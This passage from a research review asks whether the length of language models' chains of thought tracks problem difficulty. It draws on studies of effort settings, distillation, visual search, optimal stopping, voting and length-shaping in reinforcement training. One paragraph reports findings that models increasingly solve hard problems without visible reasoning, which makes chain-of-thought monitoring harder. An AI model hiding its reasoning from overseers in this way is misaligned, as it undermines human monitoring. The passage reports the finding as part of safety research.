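Hu and Wang then tested whether the agreement depends on how much effort the user asks for. They ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on the same six tasks at low, medium and high effort. Token counts correlated with human times in every task at every setting, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger one. The correlation across the six task averages was about 0.89 at all three settings. Pairing the six token averages with the six human averages at random would produce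 a correlation at least this high about one time in 60.

Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes tokens among problems, while the effort setting only limits the total. But the setting hardly changed the length of the chains. Average length on arithmetic was almost identical at low and high effort, and the differences were modest even on the tasks with longer chains. Hu and Wang point out that a stable correlation is uninformative if the manipulation fails to change the length. They treat the small changes as evidence of a ceiling, but the setting may have little effect on problems this easy.

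Even a larger change in length might not have affected the correlation. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of length and time. If high effort doubled the length of every chain, each logarithm would rise by the same amount and the correlation would stay the same. A constant correlation therefore means that the setting does not change how well relative lengths match human times. Lengths from different settings may still not be comparable.

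The statistical tests don't settle the question either. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For the three pairs of settings, the factors for an effect against no effect were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting had no effect on the correlation. Someone who started at even odds would then be about 70% confident that there was no effect. By convention, even moderate evidence requires a ratio of 3. Each test had only 12 pairs of correlations, and Hu and Wang acknowledge that the result is inconclusive, though they give weight to the nearly identical averages.

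Their arithmetic comparisons are more informative because they vary one source of difficulty at a time. They compare subtraction with addition, sums that require carrying with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. Each of these four comparisons was made in two formats and with two models, giving 16 at each effort setting. The harder version had the longer average chain in all 16 at low and medium effort and in 15 at high effort, where the exception was nearly a tie. The total of 47 out of 48 is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, since the three settings produced nearly the same chains, but even 16 out of 16 would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent.

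This seems to contradict the finding of Vankov and colleagues that extra digits made little difference. The two results are compatible if the extra digits add only a few tokens, which would be easy to miss in a sample of 12 sums. Small but consistent differences can show up in averages and still be of little use for ranking two particular sums.

Hu and Wang also found that carrying significantly slowed people on sums in numerals but not on sums in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. They argue that a general tendency to write at length could not produce such a specific match. However, a significant effect in one format and a non-significant effect in the other do not establish that the effect of carrying differs between formats. The match also does not rule out the training-data explanation, since worked solutions to sums with carrying are probably longer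 too.

### Imitating another model's chains

Developers train many smaller reasoning models to reproduce chains of thought written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. Hu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, both before and after those models were trained on its outputs.

| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
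|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six models before imitation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| The same six after imitation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

Imitation raised accuracy but made reasoning length a worse guide to how long problems take people. For two random problems from the same task, the chance that the one with the longer chain of thought also takes people longer would fall from about 68% to 61%.

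The imitators reproduced the overall spread of DeepSeek-R1's chain lengths, but their long chains were often on different problems. The correlation between their relative lengths and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.32, compared with 0.39 before the training, though that drop could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues describe the imitators as multiplying their former output by a constant factor of about 2.44, whatever the complexity. As with the effort setting, a constant factor alone would leave the correlation unchanged, so the training must also have changed the relative lengths of chains for individual problems.

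They attribute the original match to reinforcement learning, which rewards a long chain only when it leads to a right answer. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that imitation does harm, because only one model in the comparison, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning for long reasoning, and models without that training already had correlations above 0.5. Imitation also does not necessarily weaken the link between length and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues retrained models on carefully chosen examples, which strengthened the link between the number of steps a task requires and the number of tokens the models produce.

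### Searching a picture

Visual search provides another test, because psychologists know in detail how long it takes people. Someone looking for a red T among black Ts finds it in about the same time however many letters there are. If the other letters are a mixture of red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone is enough to pick out the target, and each added letter makes the search longer.

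Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, showed such displays, with 4 to 32 letters, to several models that accept images. She compared their token counts with response times from 75,910 human trials. Every model found the uniquely coloured letter without error, and its token count hardly changed with the number of letters. When a mixed display contained the target, GPT-5.5 wrote about 5 more tokens for each added letter. Its average token counts correlated at 0.73 with human times across 16 combinations of search type, number of letters and whether the target was present.

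Wick blurred the displays to check whether the extra tokens reflected search or just difficulty reading small letters. GPT-5.5 used more tokens only when the blur was extreme, and the sharp originals took at least as many tokens as the mildly blurred ones. So legibility is probably not the main reason crowded displays took more tokens.

Other models produced different token counts from the same pictures. Claude Opus 4.8, which decides how much to reason, used a median of about five tokens on this task and was still right 98% of the time on the largest mixed displays. Its token counts correlated with human times at only 0.21. The weaker model o4-mini was right only 54% of the time on those displays, close to guessing, and its token count did not clearly rise with the number of letters. Wick describes this pattern as giving up, but it could also come from a model that cannot tell the letters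 apart and does not detect that failure.

People take longer to establish that a target is absent than to find one, since they have to check more of the display. In the mixed displays, people took 25.7 milliseconds longer per extra letter when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, adding 2.9 tokens per letter for absent targets and 5.0 for present ones. Wick suggests that models may use tokens to confirm a target they have found and stop early when they are about to answer "no". But in another of her experiments, where all the letters were black and the target was a T among Ls, GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern, adding 12.5 tokens per letter for absent targets and 3.8 for present ones.

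In another experiment, models looked for a tilted bar among vertical ones or a vertical bar among tilted ones. People find the tilted bar easily, so confirming that there isn't one should also be easy, but this was the hardest case for both models. GPT-5.5 was always right, but used a median of 241 tokens to confirm that there was no tilted bar, compared with 69 to confirm that there was no vertical bar. Claude Opus 4.8 barely reasoned, and was right on only 51 of 100 displays with no tilted bar, compared with 96 of 100 with no vertical bar. The questions also differed in wording, which may account for some of the gap. Still, GPT-5.5's token counts were a better guide to what Claude found hard than to what people find hard.

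### When people's times also bend

If people stop early on very hard problems, the time they take will rise and then fall as difficulty increases. If reasoning length rises and falls in step with it, the two will correlate perfectly, but neither will distinguish the easiest problems from the hardest.

Two solvers of different ability can also disagree when both stop at the best moment. The next table applies the symmetric two-answer model, with a time penalty of 0.01, to a person and a reasoning model with four times the person's ability. Both know the difficulty in advance.

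| Problem | Person's accuracy | Person's mean time | Model's accuracy | Model's mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 86% | 13.6 | 97% | 8.2 |
| Harder | 65% | 7.1 | 86% | 13.6 |

The person spends less time on the harder problem and the model spends more, so their times would correlate negatively across problems in this range. The accuracies are close to those in relational reasoning, where people were right 72% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 94%. Yet Hu and Wang found positive correlations with the GPT-OSS models in all six tasks. People probably did not recognise the harder problems at once and give up on them, which fits Ackerman's observation that people usually spend longest on the most challenging items in a set.

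The positive correlations therefore suggest that human time and reasoning length mostly rose together, as one would expect on problems that people and models can usually solve. In the earlier studies of puzzles and unsolved mathematics, token counts began to fall only where models failed most of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 fails far less often than that on these six tasks. ARC is harder, but its average gives little evidence about whether length falls on its hardest items.

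To find out whether reasoning length still follows the time people take on harder problems, researchers would need to use problems that most people and models fail, and record how long people work before giving up. If they timed only the people who succeeded, they could miss a drop in the time people spend.

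## Are the steps of a chain of thought like independent noisy evidence?

The two-answer model of optimal stopping assumes that the solver gets new evidence about the right answer at every moment, that errors at different moments are independent, and that the quality of the evidence stays constant throughout a problem. But a language model usually has the whole problem before it starts writing its chain of thought, and any later information comes from its own computation.

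This doesn't rule the theory out, because a solver with limited ability can learn from calculation. Someone who adds up a long column twice and gets the same total has good reason to be more confident in it, even though the correct total was fixed from the start. The theory could still apply if the steps of a chain behaved like noisy observations. If they don't, reasoning length may depend on something other than the signal-to-noise ratio.

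### Counting letters

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) gave language models a task much like those psychologists use to study how people accumulate evidence. Seven open models saw a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. The basic version had 40 letters and a relative difference of 10% between the two counts, for example 22 against 18. Given the same conversation history, the models answered either immediately or after reasoning.

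The models' immediate answers were on average no better than an uninformed guess, except when the relative difference was largest, and they depended mainly on the last few letters. After reasoning, the models did better and gave nearly equal weight to letters at every position. In the chains that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote out counts, and one then went through the sequence again to check.

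The number of reasoning tokens grew markedly with the number of letters in every model. It fell only weakly as the relative difference grew, and it hardly changed when a fifth of the letters were irrelevant.

A solver that sampled letters at random until it was fairly sure would show almost the opposite pattern. The length of the sequence wouldn't matter, because each draw would favour the more common letter by the same margin whether the sequence had 20 letters or 60. The margin would matter a great deal, since reaching the same confidence takes about 16 times as many draws at a relative difference of 5% as at 20%, the two ends of the range that Xue and colleagues tested. Counting every letter in a sequence of a given length takes the same number of steps whatever the margin. The weak effect of the margin could come from models rechecking close counts, though the experiment doesn't establish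 this.

So even on a task designed around noisy evidence, reasoning length mostly reflected how much there was to count. The models were fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token. Larger models may behave differently if they can count well enough without reasoning.

### When errors carry over

A model computes each token from all the text before it, so an error at one step can affect the next. How much this matters depends on whether the error's effect fades over later steps.

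Suppose that every step gives a reading of the answer, where a positive number favours the right answer and a negative one the wrong answer. The reading is a signal $m$ plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the solver chooses according to the average of all its readings. If the errors are independent, the chance of being right after $n$ steps is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

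where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

Now let each error have a correlation $\rho$ with the one before it, $\rho^2$ with the one before that, and so on. A long chain then carries about as much information as a smaller number of independent steps:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 steps are worth about 53 independent ones.

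An error that never fades has a different effect. If a model misreads the question at the start, for instance, the same mistake may distort everything it writes afterwards. Let this shared error have standard deviation $s$ across attempts, and let the remaining errors be independent. The chance of being right is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}}\right)$$

More steps shrink $\sigma^2/n$ but do not change $s^2$, so accuracy levels off at $\Phi(m/s)$. This limit is 84% when the shared error is typically as large as the signal ($s = m$) and 69% when it is twice as large ($s = 2m$). The table compares the cases for $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$.

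| Steps | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, correlation of 0.9 | Accuracy, shared error with $s = m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 55% | 62% |
| 100 | 84% | 60% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 77% | 83% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 84% |

Correlation between steps changes the theory little if it fades as the steps get further apart. Over long chains, a correlation of 0.9 between neighboring steps has the same effect as dividing $k$, the squared signal-to-noise ratio, by 19. The solver faces a harder problem of the same kind, so the time it takes should still rise and then fall as difficulty increases.

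A shared error is more serious because further steps only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. It also makes a solver overconfident if the solver treats its errors as independent. After 1,000 steps, such a solver would usually be more than 99% confident but would be right only 83% of the time.

Shared errors could also help explain why shorter attempts at the same question are usually better, as Hassid and colleagues found. Each attempt has its own shared error, which speeds up, slows down or reverses its drift towards the right answer. With $s = m$, an attempt that drifts at twice the normal speed is about 55 times as likely to be heading for the right answer as for the wrong one. At a fifth of the normal speed, it is only about 1.5 times as likely. If all attempts stop at the same total of evidence, the slow ones finish later and are wrong more often.

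In some chains of thought, later steps depend on an early guess. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the open model Qwen3 tentatively answered "perhaps 24" on a question from the 2024 AIME, then reconsidered 16 times and reached the same answer each time. Sixteen agreeing checks would be strong evidence if they were independent, but Qwen3 made each of these with its first guess already in the context. On another question, DeepSeek-R1 guessed a fraction and soon treated the guess as established. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

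Wei and colleagues report the extreme case, in which a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 got stuck in endless rechecking on about 1% of questions from the 2024 AIME and 7% from the 2025 AIME. Such a run continues until something cuts it off, so it can be among the longest in a data set without adding any evidence.

### Tasks that need a minimum number of steps

Some problems need a long computation even though they contain no noise. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, give the example of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. A solver can read the string from left to right and remember only whether the count so far is even or odd. This takes one step per digit, so the string 00110 takes five steps and a thousand-digit string takes a thousand.

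In this task, all the evidence about the answer arrives at the final step instead of building up steadily. If the digits are random, a solver that has read 999 of the 1,000 still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, and reading the last one raises this to 100%.

The optimal stopping rule for such a task is still clear. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, a blind guess is worth 0.5 and a full count of $N$ digits is worth $1 - 0.01N$. A solver that makes no mistakes and knows $N$ should therefore read the whole string if it has fewer than 50 digits and guess immediately if it has more. Its thinking time rises in proportion to the size of the problem and then drops to zero. The solver deliberates longest on problems it always gets right, whereas in the two-answer model with noisy evidence, the longest deliberation occurs at 86% accuracy.

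Lee, Rush and Vafa studied ten tasks that can each be described as a machine that moves between a fixed set of states while it reads an input. This lets them separate two sources of difficulty, the number of steps the machine takes and the number of states it can be in. For example, in a task about following directions on a grid, more turns mean more steps, and a larger grid means more states.

For each version of a task, they sorted a model's responses by length and found the "critical length" at which answers were most often right. Across eleven models, the critical length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states. The correlation with steps was at least 0.60 in every model, while the correlation with states varied widely between models, from −0.88 to 0.84.

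They also found that tasks with similar accuracy could have different critical lengths, so success rate does not determine how much reasoning a task needs. Adding states can presumably make a task harder without lengthening the best chain. An evaluator who ranked such tasks by chain length would mostly be ranking them by the number of steps they require.

The critical length, at which a model does best, may differ from the length it usually writes, but the two are related closely enough to be useful. Lee, Rush and Vafa fitted a simple formula that predicts the critical length from the numbers of steps and states. Keeping only responses near the predicted length raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 94.3% to 97.0%. They left out tasks on which a model did little better than guessing, so their results don't show how length behaves on problems far beyond a model's ability.

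If a task needs a minimum number of steps, accuracy should stay low until the chain is long enough and then rise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Time-for-Accuracy*, using running sums whose required depth they could set. A step can also be necessary for finding an answer but not for reporting it. When the same researchers deleted steps from written solutions to grade-school problems, a model that only had to read off the answer did nearly perfectly even without early steps, but one that had to solve the problem again from the remaining steps did much worse.

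Lee, Che and Peng tested their "token complexity", which is also a minimum length, by giving models instructions such as "use only bullet points" or "write in Chinese". Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, a single length cut-off for each question separated right responses from wrong ones with 90% to 97% accuracy.

Those figures somewhat overstate how well the cut-offs work. Lee, Che and Peng chose each cut-off after seeing the responses they used it to sort, and responses to a question that a model always or never solves are easy to sort perfectly. None of the models was the kind of reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens.

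The same study suggests that models write far more than the minimum. GPT-4o averaged 635 tokens on the MATH-500 problems when told to think step by step. Lee, Che and Peng estimate that an average of 172 would be enough if each problem got only the tokens it needed.

The length of a chain of thought can also fail to reflect much of the model's computation. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI. The institute estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology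 site 凤凰网科技. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take those students up to about 6 minutes.

### Answers that settle early

In the sampling model, the solver's answer can change at any point during deliberation. Datta, Zhao and colleagues tested how often this happens in chains of thought in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). They cut a chain off after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded how its answer changed.

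For the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. When it did change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Across the models tested, about half of the reasoning tokens came after that point. On three harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026 and expert-level science questions, the share was between 32% and 67%.

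The averages cover very different tasks. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in about 2% of chains when it had to choose a software tool, but in 81% on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Reasoning evidently affects the answer on problems that require calculation.

The shares also seem to leave out chains in which the answer never changed. Nearly every chain for choosing tools has the same answer from beginning to end, so including those chains would bring the share for that task close to 100%, but Datta and colleagues report 41%. The true proportion of text that comes after the answer has settled is therefore probably more than half.

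It is tempting to treat all this later text as wasted, but even a perfectly rational solver would keep working after its answer last changed. In the two-answer model, the leading answer changes whenever the running total crosses zero, and the solver must then collect enough evidence to reach a threshold. With thresholds at log-odds of $\pm L$, the mean time after the last change, as a share of the mean total time, is

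$$\frac{x\coth x - 1}{x\tanh x}, \qquad x = \frac{L}{2}$$

For the five problems used earlier to illustrate optimal stopping, this share runs from 34% on the hardest to 56% on the easiest, close to the range Datta and colleagues report for hard benchmarks. So a long stretch of text after the final change is not by itself evidence against the sampling model, because the solver can't rule out another change at that point.

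A better test is to stop chains early and see how much accuracy falls. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to detect when an answer had settled. Stopping Qwen3-4B at that point saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

Wei and colleagues used another model and manual checks to find where Qwen3-32B's chains first reach a definite conclusion, which they call the reasoning completion point. On average, this point came about 63% of the way through the chain on the 2024 AIME, 61% on the 2025 AIME and 43% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

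They then tried to detect this point automatically by watching for when the end-of-reasoning marker becomes one of the most probable next tokens. On GPQA Diamond, this shortened Qwen3-32B's output by 44%, while accuracy changed from 69.5% to 71.2%.

The sampling model predicts a noticeable loss of accuracy from such a cut. In the earlier example, if the solver lowered its threshold enough to save 44% of its time, its accuracy on the second-hardest of the five problems would fall from 73% to about 68%. Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem implies that no other stopping rule could be more accurate for the same average time. A model with two answers only roughly describes questions with four options, but the result suggests that the last part of the chain carries less evidence than the earlier parts.

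Later steps can make an answer worse. Wei and colleagues checked wrong answers on GPQA Diamond by hand and found that most errors came from later reflection, after the model had already reasoned correctly, and few came from the first pass through the problem. In the sampling model, by contrast, more evidence improves the solver's accuracy on average.

The surplus also makes lengths harder to compare. Suppose an AIME question and a GPQA question each take 5,000 tokens to reach a definite conclusion. If each chain followed the average for its benchmark, 2024 AIME or GPQA Diamond, the full chains would have about 7,900 and 11,600 tokens. Judged by length, the GPQA question would look nearly 50% harder, only because the model kept writing for longer after reaching a conclusion. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in where the completion point falls across questions, so an evaluator can't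 correct for this with a fixed percentage.

The kind of computation may change with difficulty too. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tracked the path that a model's internal activations take while it writes. They measured how direct the path is by dividing the distance between its ends by its total length. Longer paths are almost always less direct, which may explain why harder problems at first seemed to have less direct paths.

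With a correction for the number of tokens, the activations followed more direct paths on harder problems in programming and logic. On programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for similar models without reasoning training. In mathematics, it was only 0.05 for reasoning models. If the activations moved like a running total of evidence, a harder problem would have a weaker drift, and so a less direct path, than an easier problem with a chain of the same length. The programming results show the opposite. However, the activations encode much besides evidence about the answer, so this is only evidence against the simplest reading of the sampling model, and it doesn't show how informative each step is.

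### Separate attempts as votes

The sampling model fits much better when each observation is a whole attempt. If a user asks a model the same question several times in separate conversations, no attempt affects the others, so the answers are independent draws from the same distribution, given the question. People often combine such draws by submitting the most frequent answer.

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, work out when to stop collecting votes. Their rule is to stop when the current leader is, with probability of at least $1-\delta$, the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose that there are only two possible answers and that the commoner one has a known share $p$ of attempts. The rule then says to stop once one answer leads by at least

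$$\frac{\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

votes, rounded up to a whole number. This is Wald's test again. With $p = 0.6$ and 95% confidence, the required lead is eight, as it was for the Navy's projectiles.

| Share of attempts giving the commoner answer | Lead required for 95% confidence | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 3 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 8 | 37 |
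| 55% | 15 | 136 |

With more than two possible answers, the exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because it has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to their unknown shares. Huang and colleagues prove that keeping track of the two leading answers, and lumping the rest together, is almost as good when the required confidence is high. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two commonest answers, the average number of attempts is then roughly

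$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(p_1-p_2)\ln(p_1/p_2)}$$

The denominator is how much each attempt increases, on average, the log-odds of the most common answer against the second most common. It corresponds to $2k$ in the continuous model, so the formula again divides a distance by a speed.

One simulation had eight answers, and the two most common had shares of 50% and 20%. The formula gives about 11 attempts for 95% confidence. The simplified rule took 12.4 attempts on average and picked the most common answer 96.4% of the time. An older rule that uses no information about the shares picked it 99.5% of the time but took 24.6 attempts, partly because it collected more evidence than 95% confidence required.

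A user rarely knows the shares in advance but can estimate what they typically look like from other questions. Huang and colleagues tried this on everyday-knowledge questions by redrawing answers from 40 recorded attempts per question. At 99% confidence, LLaMA-3.1-405B needed 9.1 attempts instead of 12.0, and the chosen answers were right 89.3% of the time instead of 90.0%.

The rule finds the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. With the older rule, voting always identified Qwen-2.5-72B's most common answer, but that answer was right for only 87.6% of questions, so more votes could not raise the accuracy. A mistake in one attempt doesn't carry over to the others, but anything the model misunderstands affects them all, like the shared error in a single chain.

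The number of votes needed therefore shows how divided a model's answers are, which is not the same as how hard the question is. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its attempts, the rule stops after two or three votes on average, as it would on a question the model gets right 90% of the time.

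## Do models stop because further thinking would not pay?

A model may write less on the hardest problems because the expected benefit of further thinking is too small to justify the extra computation. The pattern could also be a habit learned from its training text or a side effect of the training method. The distinction matters to evaluators because a model that stops based on expected benefit should do so on unfamiliar problems too, while a habit may not carry over.

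Researchers can test whether a model stops optimally by checking that using more tokens carries some penalty for it, that it has some estimate of how hard the problem is, and that its stopping point depends on both.

### What a token costs

Long thought uses up a person's time, but training discourages a model from using more tokens only if the reward depends on their number, and often it does not. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used the simplest reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the two-answer model, the longest mean time is $0.136/c$, which grows without limit as the penalty $c$ on thinking time approaches zero. A solver with no such penalty should therefore keep thinking until it reaches its token limit.

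A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to write less on hard problems, as long as more thinking helps at all, because stopping early would lower its expected reward and gain it nothing. It would lose little by stopping early on an easy problem, where it is already nearly certain of the answer.

Training runs have a token limit. According to *Cliff* (2026), which proposes a way to reward the sound part of a wrong solution, attempts that exceed the limit almost always earn no reward, and this keeps length down. But the limit imposes no penalty on attempts that stay within it, so it encourages models to finish in time, not to give up on a hard problem with most of their tokens unused.

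Training that rewards only correct answers also teaches a model very little about problems it never solves. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several attempts at a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. In the studies of puzzles and unsolved mathematics, token counts decreased mainly on problems that models almost never solve, so the length of those attempts must come largely from training on other problems.

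Developers can also penalize length directly. The constant penalty in the table comes from *To Think or Not to Think*. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared the methods in the last two rows. The last column follows from the theory, for a problem where a guess is worthless.

| Training reward | Price of a token | Best policy on a very hard problem |
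|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, with a token limit | None until the limit | Continue to the limit |
| Correctness minus length divided by the maximum length | The same everywhere | Stop early |
| Correctness, with a penalty for long right answers | None if the answer is wrong | Continue to the limit |
| Correctness minus a penalty scaled by the success rate on the question | Up to 16 times lower on hard questions, with 16 attempts per question | Stop, but later than at a constant price |

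Only the constant penalty per token reproduces the theory's objective, with $c$ equal to 1 divided by the maximum length. If that maximum were 16,000 tokens, the mean length in the two-answer model would never exceed about 2,200 tokens. Penalizing length only in right answers has nearly the opposite effect on hard problems, because a failed attempt isn't penalized however long it is. We therefore can't tell what optimal stopping predicts for a model without knowing which reward its developer used.

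### When researchers set the price

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota trained small models with penalties of different strengths. On the 2024 AIME, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right using about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens for the version trained without a penalty.

This is hard to reconcile with optimal stopping. The penalty-free model could have written 6,600 tokens, and its reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. If training had found the best stopping rule for that reward, the model should have been at least as accurate as any penalised version. The result does not hold in every test, though. The penalty-free version of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, matched or slightly beat the best penalised versions. On the harder 2025 AIME, both models became more accurate as they wrote more, over the whole range tested.

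The same study found that accuracy can fall as chains grow longer because individual answers differ more often from the most common answer over many attempts, even though that common answer is right on more problems. If a solver were gathering independent evidence, its attempts should agree more closely the longer they run. Truncation does not explain the decline, which remained when Nohara and colleagues doubled the test-time limit to 64,000 tokens.

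Penalising length does not guarantee that a model will learn to think less either. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Qwen3-4B's chains first became shorter under a constant length penalty, as intended, but grew again later in training, mostly because wrong answers were getting longer. Rewarding length instead did produce longer chains, but in the later stages the extra text tended to be repetitive. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports something similar when training becomes unstable, with models repeating themselves until they reach the context limit. Some very long chains are therefore breakdowns in generation rather than signs that the model judged the problem to need more work.

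### How averaging can lengthen wrong answers

GRPO has a side effect on length that depends on a detail of its arithmetic. For each attempt $i$ at a question, it computes an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. But the original method averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token gets a push of $A_i$ divided by the attempt's length.

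Suppose two wrong attempts, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 4,000, have the same advantage. Each token of the longer attempt then receives a quarter of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does. Likewise, among right answers, the tokens of short ones are reinforced most. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that training therefore favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model both ways. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, this growth was much smaller, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five popular open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older training method, although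 PPO's formula does not contain it.

Other analyses find an effect in the same direction. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that a model trained on both right and wrong attempts writes longer outputs than one trained only on right attempts. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar result for PPO, which under common settings favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

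The size of the effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as fairly minor in GRPO, where the contributions of right and wrong attempts roughly balance, and more serious in a related method called GSPO. Nohara and colleagues found that wrong answers became much longer than right ones when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the original averaging, but not when they trained a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The first model's attempts at the same question varied much more in length, which makes the unequal weights matter more.

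*Cliff* seems to contradict all this. It measures the net push on length in a group of $N$ attempts as

$$\Phi = N\sigma\,(L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the two $L$s are the average lengths of right and wrong attempts. By this formula GRPO lengthens responses only if right answers are already longer than wrong ones. Since wrong runs are usually the longer ones, as in HorizonMath, training should make chains shorter.

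However, the formula gives every token in an attempt the full advantage and does not divide by the attempt's length. With that division, each attempt contributes roughly its advantage, and because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the pressure on length almost vanishes. By this rough estimate, dividing by length makes wrong answers longer mainly by removing the pressure that would otherwise shorten them.

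Either way, a model can come to write more on problems it gets wrong without estimating what further thought would achieve. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* states that low accuracy during training leads to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones. The analysis does not establish that this happens separately for different kinds of question, but if it does, it would produce a correlation between length and difficulty as a by-product of the arithmetic.

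### Is there an early estimate of difficulty?

The inverse-U requires a solver to recognise a very hard problem before spending much time on it. Models have some information of this kind from the start. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted success from a model's activations before it wrote anything, and *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a linear predictor can do the same for the number of reasoning tokens. The latter study, mostly on Qwen models, also found directions in the activations that control length. Strengthening or weakening the activity along these directions changed how much the model wrote, possibly by changing the probability of the token that ends the reasoning.

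A quantity that is set before the reasoning starts and influences when it ends could be an early estimate of difficulty, or of something simpler. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) points out that when a model has to say whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, the length of its reasoning is usually proportional to the length of the string, which the model can read off the question. On less regular tasks, the study found little sign of an overall plan in the activations at the start of a chain.

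Chain length also responds to things unrelated to difficulty. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) took the beginning of an existing chain and replaced only its first token. The model then wrote significantly more if the new token was one that typically opens long chains, and less if it was one that typically opens short chains. The problem and nearly all of the work so far were identical, so the value of further thought should have been the same.

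### Learning length by imitation

A model can also learn to write more on harder problems by copying a procedure that takes longer on them. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) set up this situation deliberately in *Performative Thinking?*. They generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid with Wilson's algorithm and solved each with A*, a standard search procedure that explores the most promising squares first. They then trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch to write out the search log, followed by the route.

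The number of operations A* needs is an exact measure of difficulty in this set-up, and the training text contains a log whose length corresponds exactly to that number. The training does not reward the model for using fewer tokens.

On new mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and its logs were visibly longer when the true search was longer. This relationship disappeared on mazes in another style, from an earlier study called Searchformer. Across five kinds of maze, with 1,000 examples of each, the two lengths were only loosely related.

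The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. An empty grid is trivial for a person, but A* may examine many squares when many routes are equally short. Even so, the length of the model's chain of thought had very little relation to the length of A*'s actual search.

Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it needs. Their evidence against a link with computation is stronger than their evidence for a link with distance from the training data. The model could hardly have matched the length of a search it could not carry out, so the result on empty grids mostly shows that it had not learned A* in a form that works outside Wilson mazes. The model was also small and trained only by imitation, whereas large reasoning models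 have seen far more varied text and have usually also had reinforcement learning.

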